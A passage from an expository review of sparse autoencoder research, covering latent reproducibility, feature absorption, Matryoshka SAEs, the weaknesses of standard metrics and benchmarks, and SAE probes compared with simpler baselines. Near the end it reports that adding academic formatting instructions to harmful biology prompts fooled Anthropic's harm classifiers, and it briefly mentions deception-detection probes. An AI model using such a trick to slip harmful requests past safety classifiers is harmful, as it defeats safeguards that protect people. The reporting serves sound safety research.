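
Even when a latent has the same partner, the two can respond to different things if their directions are far apart. In one moderately aligned pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

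Reconstruction converged much earlier. With 25 or 50 million tokens, it was generally very close to the reference, although most latents in both kinds of SAE still had no close match. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latents. Absorption did not systematically fall with more data.

These percentages may overstate the agreement. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. With different seeds as well as different amounts of data, agreement would probably be lower. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, 50 million tokens is about 3,000 per latent, close to the 2,500 that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 SAE. If agreement depends mainly on tokens per latent, a second GPT-4 SAE might also differ a lot from the first.

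Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents would match with enough data, but only if the training objective has a single best set of latents and training finds it. Either condition may fail. If several sets are about equally good, more data can't determine which one a run will reach.

Latents that vary between seeds are not necessarily noise. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and others found in 2026 that these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction but cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Two runs can represent the same subspace with different directions, just as two people can describe positions on a floor with different pairs of axes.

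Matching directions may also be the wrong test for some purposes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also compares matched latents by how removing them affects the output of DINOv2, a vision model. The share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with similar directions, which seems sensible for anyone planning to edit a model with its latents. These results don't establish whether language models show the same trend.

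### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025, try to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. They are named after Russian nesting dolls. The SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents, then with a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors:

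loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖²

The 16,384-latent version that Ghosh and colleagues trained has nested dictionaries of 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 latents. The smallest has to reconstruct activations without using the more specialized latents outside it, so its own latents need to be broadly useful.

To see how this discourages absorption in the earlier example, suppose the general latent is in the smaller of two nested dictionaries and the specific latent is only in the full one.

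| Code | Active latents per token | Error of the small dictionary | Error of the full dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire when they should | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| The specific latent absorbs the general feature | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |

Absorption still saves 0.02 active latents per token, but it now increases the total error by 0.02 because the small dictionary misses both features on the special-case tokens. This protection depends on the two latents being at different levels. If they were at the same level, every nested dictionary would contain both or neither, and absorption would not increase the error.

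Bussmann and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests from 2025, Matryoshka SAEs similarly scored slightly lower on the usual measures but much better on tests of whether latents keep concepts separate, and this advantage grew with width. They are therefore one of the few designs for which a larger dictionary doesn't simply make the problem worse.

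Small dictionaries cause a different distortion. Because a fifth of the tokens with the general feature in the example also contain the special case, the small dictionary can lower its error by tilting the general latent slightly towards the special case. If the two errors have equal weight and both latents fire when they should, the best decoder direction is about g + 0.11s, so the SAE adds a trace of the special case even when it is absent. Researchers call this kind of mixing feature hedging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside absorption as a way SAEs corrupt features.

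Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the latents match the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average L0. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. TopK recovered 43%. The Matryoshka SAE recovered a few more moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

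The features in this experiment occurred independently, so they had no hierarchy that could cause absorption. The data also had a true set of features, and the SAEs were the right width to recover it. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered three. SAEs can therefore fail to find a true set of features that exists, so disagreement between them is weak evidence that a language model has no such set.

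### Other remedies

OrtSAE, another design from 2025, penalizes latents with similar decoder directions. In the earlier example, the general latent and the absorbing latent have a cosine similarity of 0.71, while two faithful latents would have a similarity of zero, so the penalty acts directly on absorption. However, if the subject model really contains the tight clusters of features that Bricken and colleagues described, forcing the latents apart would misrepresent those features.

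Researchers may also be able to leave absorption in place and correct for it afterwards. An absorbing latent detects only the special case but adds both features to the reconstruction, so its encoder and decoder directions differ. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to find absorbed features and recover the hierarchy between them, though they note that the directions can differ for other reasons. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of checking whether a latent is reproducible before drawing scientific conclusions from it. This check requires at least one more training run and doesn't repair latents that fail it.

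### Latents can be useful without being unique

The evidence against canonical latents is fairly strong. Width, sparsity and the random seed all change which latents an SAE learns, and larger dictionaries contain combinations as well as new concepts. Leask and colleagues say SAEs may still be useful tools, and recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise treat the latents as one practical way to decompose the activations, not as a universal list of what the model uses.

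How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Raising the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model invent an error message, and that result would stand even if an SAE trained from another seed had divided code errors differently. But a claim that the model has exactly eleven San Francisco features would depend on the dictionary. A claim that a model isn't being deceptive because no deception latent fired would also depend on it, since the SAE might have missed the feature or absorbed it into a more specific latent.

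Absorption threatens usefulness more directly than seed dependence does, because it creates gaps in what a single latent detects. A researcher could still combine several latents to cover the gaps, and some tasks can tolerate a few misses. The practical test is whether the latent does the job better than an alternative, and Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE did as well as the linear probe at identifying first letters.

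## Do the standard metrics show that the latents are meaningful?

Researchers usually evaluate a new SAE first with a few standard scores, mainly reconstruction error at a given L0, loss recovered and automated interpretability, rather than on a practical task. They treat an improvement in these scores as progress. None of the scores measures how well the latents match the subject model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features. The scores are proxies, and an SAE can do well on any of them and still be of little use.

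### Reconstruction and loss recovered

Reconstruction error at fixed sparsity is, in principle, the easiest metric to improve without making the latents more meaningful. The extreme case described earlier, with unlimited width and one active latent per token, would reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing. Absorption is a milder form of this problem, and it occurs in practice. The metric also weights each part of the activation by its size, whether or not the subject model uses that part.

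Loss recovered deals with the last of these problems. Researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model finish its computation and measure how well it predicts the next token. The score is

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction and H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

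OpenAI's 16M SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the residual stream, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues explain that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of it. If a model's loss is 2 normally and 12 with zeros, recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18, which is 9% above normal. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a 9% increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

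Gao and colleagues consider the compute comparison more natural. It is more informative, but it requires a curve of loss against training compute for the subject model's family, which outsiders often lack. Neither version tests interpretability, because an "SAE" that passed the activation through unchanged would score 100% on both.

### OpenAI's other measures

Gao and colleagues also measured three other things, mostly on GPT-2 small.

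- Probe loss measures whether the SAE has a latent for a concept that researchers expect to find. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as sentiment or language identification, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result.
- Explainability measures whether a simple pattern of tokens, with wildcards, predicts when a latent fires. It counts both recall (the share of the latent's activations that the pattern catches) and precision (the share of the pattern's matches on which the latent fires).
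- Ablation sparsity measures whether removing a single latent changes the model's predictions for only a few tokens.

All three metrics generally improved as the dictionary grew. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's paper that the scaling laws track something more useful than reconstruction. Raising the number of active latents improved probe loss and ablation sparsity but made the token patterns worse. These trends no longer held when the number approached 768, the dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

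Some of the improvement with width could come from other causes, though. Probe loss uses only the best-matching latent, so a wider dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. When a latent splits into narrower ones, each is also easier to describe with a token pattern, and removing it will probably affect fewer predictions. Gao and colleagues note that probe loss relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

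### Automated interpretability

The automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires, is the metric closest to what researchers want from an SAE. But descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" scored highly under an earlier OpenAI method, which depended mostly on recall. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

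Adding random texts that don't activate the latent helps only a little. If half the test texts contain "don't stop" and the other half are random, few of the random ones will contain "stop", so the broad description will still classify nearly all the texts correctly. It would misclassify texts like "the bus stop", but a random sample seldom includes them.

Averaging the scores over latents causes another problem. As described earlier, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to weight each latent by how often it fires:

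weighted score = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here sᵢ is a latent's interpretability score and fᵢ is the share of tokens on which it fires. The denominator equals L0, so the weighted score is an average over active latents, while the ordinary average counts every latent in the dictionary equally.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately useless SAE. For an activation with N dimensions, N uninterpretable latents reconstruct it completely, and each of the other latents fires on one particular pair of adjacent tokens. With 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, and 73,728 latents, 3% of the latents would be uninterpretable. If those scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the ordinary average would be 0.97. But if the uninterpretable latents fired on every token, the weighted score would be below 0.001, because at most one token-pair latent can fire at a time.

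An L0 above 2,000 would make the problem with this SAE obvious, but a more realistic case is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50, and 100 uninterpretable latents each fire on a quarter of all tokens. Those 100 would make up half of the active latents on a typical token but less than 0.1% of the dictionary, so they would barely affect the ordinary average.

The weighted score has the opposite weakness. A few hundred frequent latents can dominate it, so it reveals little about the rare ones. It also depends heavily on the test text. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, which seems right.

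### SAEs on random transformers

A high interpretability score could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the subject model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

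| Version | Weights | Token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | random | learned |
| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Step 0 | the model's values before training | the model's values before training |
| Noise control | learned | new random vector each time a token appears |

The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and had 64 times as many latents as the model had dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each of 100 random latents per SAE, then judged whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in sample texts.

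For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. Using ten times as much training data on two of the models gave similar results.

The noise control helps to explain this. In the randomised models, each token still has the same embedding every time it appears, so information about the token survives as it passes through the network. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse z but different directions. An SAE can then learn latents for individual tokens, even though the model has learned nothing. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks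 make their inputs look sparser, but the researchers did not determine which effect matters more.

The latents of trained and randomised models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features, while in randomised models it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

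The description of one latent from a fully randomised model was about people or entities with authority or possessions. The latent's top examples were all the token "Stark", from Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The latent appears to detect a single token, although its description sounds like an abstract concept.

Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since the network does perform the simple computation of preserving its input. On this view, the SAE has worked, and the mistake is to treat its interpretability score as evidence of learned computation. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

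In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the randomised versions of small models scored relatively low, but the gap between randomised and trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

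The larger models also had larger SAEs, and scores rose with size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to classify. If so, part of the rise in interpretability scores with dictionary width could occur without the SAE finding anything the model had learned.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. Their synthetic experiment, described earlier, had shown that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the known features. Real activations have no known features to check against, so they tested how well an SAE scores when it can't learn some of its components.

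In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder directions, so the SAE could learn only its thresholds and decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

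| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-latent probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most relevant to a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing is measured with a test called RAVEL. For example, the test copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

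The SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match trained ones, and that the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The word "match" overstates these results. The paper's headline comparison takes its probing score from the version with the frozen decoder and its editing score from the version with the nearly random decoder, and no single version matches the trained SAE on every metric. In Korznikov and colleagues' own tests, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

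The version with the best scores is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that almost no feature will have a similarity of 0.8 or more to a random starting direction, but a latent could tilt a long way towards a feature without reaching a similarity of 0.8 to it.

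They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a tilt of about 0.31. One-latent probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so these scores don't depend much on the extra freedom. But the encoder could still learn in both cases. Probing and automated interpretability depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a random decoder is a weak control for them.

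Freezing the encoder is a better control for these scores, and it lowered them more. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Its probe accuracy was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that raw residual-stream coordinates achieve on the same layer in a standard benchmark. Training the encoder therefore seems to improve these scores, although by less than one might expect when comparing a learned dictionary with a random one.

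In the editing test, even an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. On layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the partly random ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. These scores may be similar only because none of the edits had much effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that groups of latents may be meaningful even if single ones aren't. When the probe could use five latents, the best partly random SAEs were 3% to 8% less accurate than the trained ones, in relative terms. They think this gap is modest, and note that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time. They present the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of the method itself, and the evidence supports that narrower claim. Beating these controls by a wide margin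 would be better evidence that a new SAE's latents are meaningful than high scores alone.

### SAEBench

A broader set of tests should be harder to satisfy by accident. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Loss recovered and automated interpretability are two of the eight. The others are:

- one-latent probing, feature absorption and RAVEL
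- unlearning, which suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which takes a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and removes latents for the unwanted one
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.

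Designs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on other measures. With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered. Yet in the usual range of sparsity they were the best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, one-latent probing, SCR and TPP). The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered and also trailed on most other measures, so reconstruction was of some use as a guide, but it was a poor guide for choosing among the newer designs.

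Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also got worse at SCR. A researcher who looked only at the standard scores would have seen improvement even though the latents became worse at isolating concepts.

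Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting and absorption. But all the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so the wider ones had fewer tokens per latent and may have been further from convergence. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents concepts like professions less well.

SAEBench's practical measures are still fairly artificial. For example, Gemma 2 2B had learned enough of the relevant material for only one of the available unlearning tests. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the tasks. The benchmark is better suited to comparing SAEs with one another than to showing that any of them is worth using.

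### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Some of these tests don't work well even for comparing SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, examined six of its evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

He began by scoring the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores had to come from the test itself. He used that variation to calculate how large a difference between two single scores must be before it is likely to be real.

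| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The original one-latent probing test is also too noisy for fine comparisons. On that test, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder scored 0.029 lower than the trained SAE. That gap would not count as reliable between single runs, although their figures are averages over three runs.

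Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

To check the tests against a known answer, he trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 features, some arranged in hierarchies, and measured how closely each SAE's dictionary matched the true feature directions. A rank correlation of 1 between a test's scores and this measure would mean both put the SAEs in the same order.

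Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks about features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when it removed 10 latents, but −0.64 when it removed 500. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

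This weakens part of the case in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five measures, including the two that failed, and the finding that SCR declines with width also relies on one of them. The finding that absorption worsens doesn't depend on either, and RAVEL's combined score was very repeatable. But a repeatable test isn't necessarily valid, and Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability against the synthetic features because both need real language.

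The results also partly answer Korznikov and colleagues, since sparse probing does provide information about whether an SAE has found the right features. It separates poor SAEs from decent ones better than it separates good ones from one another. When the probe could use 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

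Similar SAEs were even harder to rank on a real model. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Many published improvements to SAEs are small changes of this kind, so a single set of benchmark results is weak evidence that one of them helped.

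Sae-probes was the most reliable test. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits its classifiers more carefully, so more data might improve the other tests too.

### Interpretability and steering

A good interpretability score might still be useful if it predicted how well an SAE works for other uses. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they compared the average interpretability score with a steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether amplifying a latent brought its concept into the output while keeping the answer fluent and relevant to the instruction.

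The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. If ties are rare, this means that the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The correlation between interpretability and steering scores depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token, fell to 0.18 at 160, and was slightly negative but not statistically significant at 520 and 820. The average across the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore exist because sparser SAEs tend to do better on both scores, and not because interpretability helps with steering.

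Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering. They measured how much amplifying each latent changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and selected the latents with the largest changes in either direction. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation among the selected latents was about zero.

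One likely reason is that the two scores measure different parts of a latent. The interpretability score depends on when the latent fires, which the encoder determines, while steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation. A description can accurately identify the texts that activate a latent even if the latent has little effect on the model's output. For steering, researchers would do better to choose latents by their measured effect on the output than by their descriptions.

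## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

SAEs could often do the tasks that researchers set them, but a simpler method usually did at least as well. A success with an SAE therefore means little without a baseline, which is another method to compare it against. If a classifier built on latents scores 0.95 and a linear probe trained on the same examples scores 0.96, the SAE has added work without improving accuracy.

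A probe trained on SAE latents starts at a disadvantage to one trained on the model's activations, because the latents are computed from those activations and leave out some of their information. Researchers hoped the latents would still help when training data was scarce or noisy, because the probe would only have to find the few relevant latents instead of learning a new direction.

For more than a year after the first papers applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models, few people tested whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks. In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues knew of only three studies in which SAEs had helped on a practical task and only two in which they had not (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

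### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the most thorough comparison so far. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and deliberately included hard tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement follows logically from another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20, where the baselines worked best.

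Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fitted only to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. The baselines were logistic regression with and without principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the raw activations.

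The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The main test, which Kantamneni and colleagues call the "quiver of arrows", simulates choosing a method without seeing the test data. They train all the baselines, pick the one with the best validation AUC, and record its test AUC, then repeat the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test AUC is the SAE's contribution, and it can be negative. Suppose the best baseline is logistic regression, with a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. Adding the SAE probe changes the choice and lowers the test AUC by 0.01.

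This procedure guards against a mistake that the two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, had made in an earlier, favourable post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" In a later post, they explain that SAEs had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets because the comparison used the best test scores, and the best of many test scores is partly luck. When they had to choose by validation score, they couldn't reliably pick the better method.

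With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This was expected because a dense probe trained on plenty of data leaves little room for improvement. Any advantage from working with concepts was expected to appear in the harder settings.

| Setting | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
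|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | all baselines, with and without SAE probes | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | all baselines, with and without SAE probes | no average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no gain |
| Distribution shift | altered test texts on 8 tasks | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

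The last two settings needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it couldn't guide the choice of probe. In the hard settings, the procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, but this didn't improve results on average.

Sparse autoencoders didn't help even with a handful of examples, which is a little surprising because a probe on 16 latents has few weights to learn. One possible reason is that those 16 must first be picked from a dictionary of 16,000 or more, and with four or five examples some irrelevant latents will separate the classes by chance.

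The distribution-shift tests included translated texts and questions in which cartoon characters replaced historical figures. Kantamneni and colleagues traced one failure to a single latent that fires on the phrase "living room". It detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. They also asked a language model to rank the latents in a probe by relevance and dropped the ones that looked spurious. Because the latents themselves failed to generalise, this raised the AUC by only 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

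SAE width made relatively little difference to probe performance, while a higher L0 improved it. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probes on the newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though those designs had much better reconstruction. A lab that used the scaling laws to reduce reconstruction error would therefore have had little reason to expect better classifiers.

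### Finding faults in a dataset

One attraction of SAE probes is that a person can read descriptions of the latents the probes use. Kantamneni and colleagues used these descriptions to look for problems in their own datasets.

One task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single latent achieved an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of each text and found that AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. This revealed a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with how humans and ChatGPT write.

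Another task used CoLA, an established dataset of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from the widest SAE seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority classification differed from the label for 25% of them.

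The researchers were able to make both discoveries with logistic regression too, so neither showed an advantage for SAEs. When they ran a logistic regression version of the human-or-AI probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly on punctuation. The logistic regression probe for CoLA also flagged mislabelled sentences.

On CoLA, the latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on sentences where the models' vote contradicted the original label. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on those with correct labels. A classifier that depends less on the labels will copy fewer of their errors but also learn less from the correct ones.

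Kantamneni and Engels still consider this kind of work the best case for SAEs. Using SAEs was much easier in practice, because websites such as Neuronpedia already hold descriptions and examples for each latent. They also think their baseline would miss a spurious feature that was only the second or third most important, because it is a probe and gives only one direction, whereas an SAE gives a list. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much time the list saves.

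The automatic descriptions need checking, though. The latent that best detected Italian places had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Pooling over the whole prompt

The strongest earlier evidence for SAE classifiers came from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

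They found that performance depended on how the classifier combined the tokens of a prompt. It could use only the last token, or it could use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic test sets written by language models. On the "human" test set, raw activations did slightly better than latents from a 1M SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so the classifier may have overfitted to quirks of the synthetic data.

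Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak, because Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had max-pooled each coordinate of the raw activations, as they had done with the SAE latents. A latent's maximum is the strongest sign of its concept in the prompt, but a coordinate of the residual stream has no such clear meaning, so its maximum is close to arbitrary. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling coordinates works poorly.

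They built a better baseline, an attention probe. It learns two directions, q and v. The direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe measures there:

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … , where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / (exp(x₁·q) + exp(x₂·q) + …)

If xₜ·q is 4 at one token of a ten-token prompt and 0 at the other nine, that token gets about 86% of the weight. The probe can therefore pick out a single informative token, as the SAE could with max-pooling.

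SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%. More than half of that gain disappeared when the baselines received the same help. With attention probes added to the baselines, and each side able to choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets. The direction is clear, but the percentages are rough because they correspond to one, nine and four datasets out of 46, although the paper gives the sample size as 60.

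Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic also tested their classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. Classifiers using SAE latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those using raw activations, the opposite of what happened with the living-room latent. Anthropic had trained this SAE on a mixture with 90% biology data, so it probably had unusually good latents for the subject. A specialised SAE may generalise where a general one fails, but a single comparison in preliminary work is weak evidence for that.

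The Anthropic team also found a spurious correlation. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts fooled both that classifier and the one that didn't use the SAE. Phrases the team found by inspecting individual coordinates were far less effective. Here the latents helped people understand a failure in the classifier without the SAE, which is useful even if that classifier is the one to deploy because it takes less compute.

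Some results still favour SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and others in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. The probes used every latent across several tokens, but only recorded whether each latent fired. However, the baselines used only one token, the same weakness as before.

Apollo Research also used ordinary probes to detect deception, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, cites that paper and the study of 113 datasets when it describes the value of SAEs for labelled tasks as contested. Goodfire thinks these evaluations may underrate SAEs, because most use clean labels and test data that resembles the training data. This objection only partly applies to Kantamneni and colleagues, who did test noisy labels and shifted data. However, they flipped labels at random, whereas people who label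 real data tend to repeat the same mistakes.

### Steering

Steering is a different kind of test because it aims to change the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, is the main comparison, and it tests both steering and detection on the same concepts.

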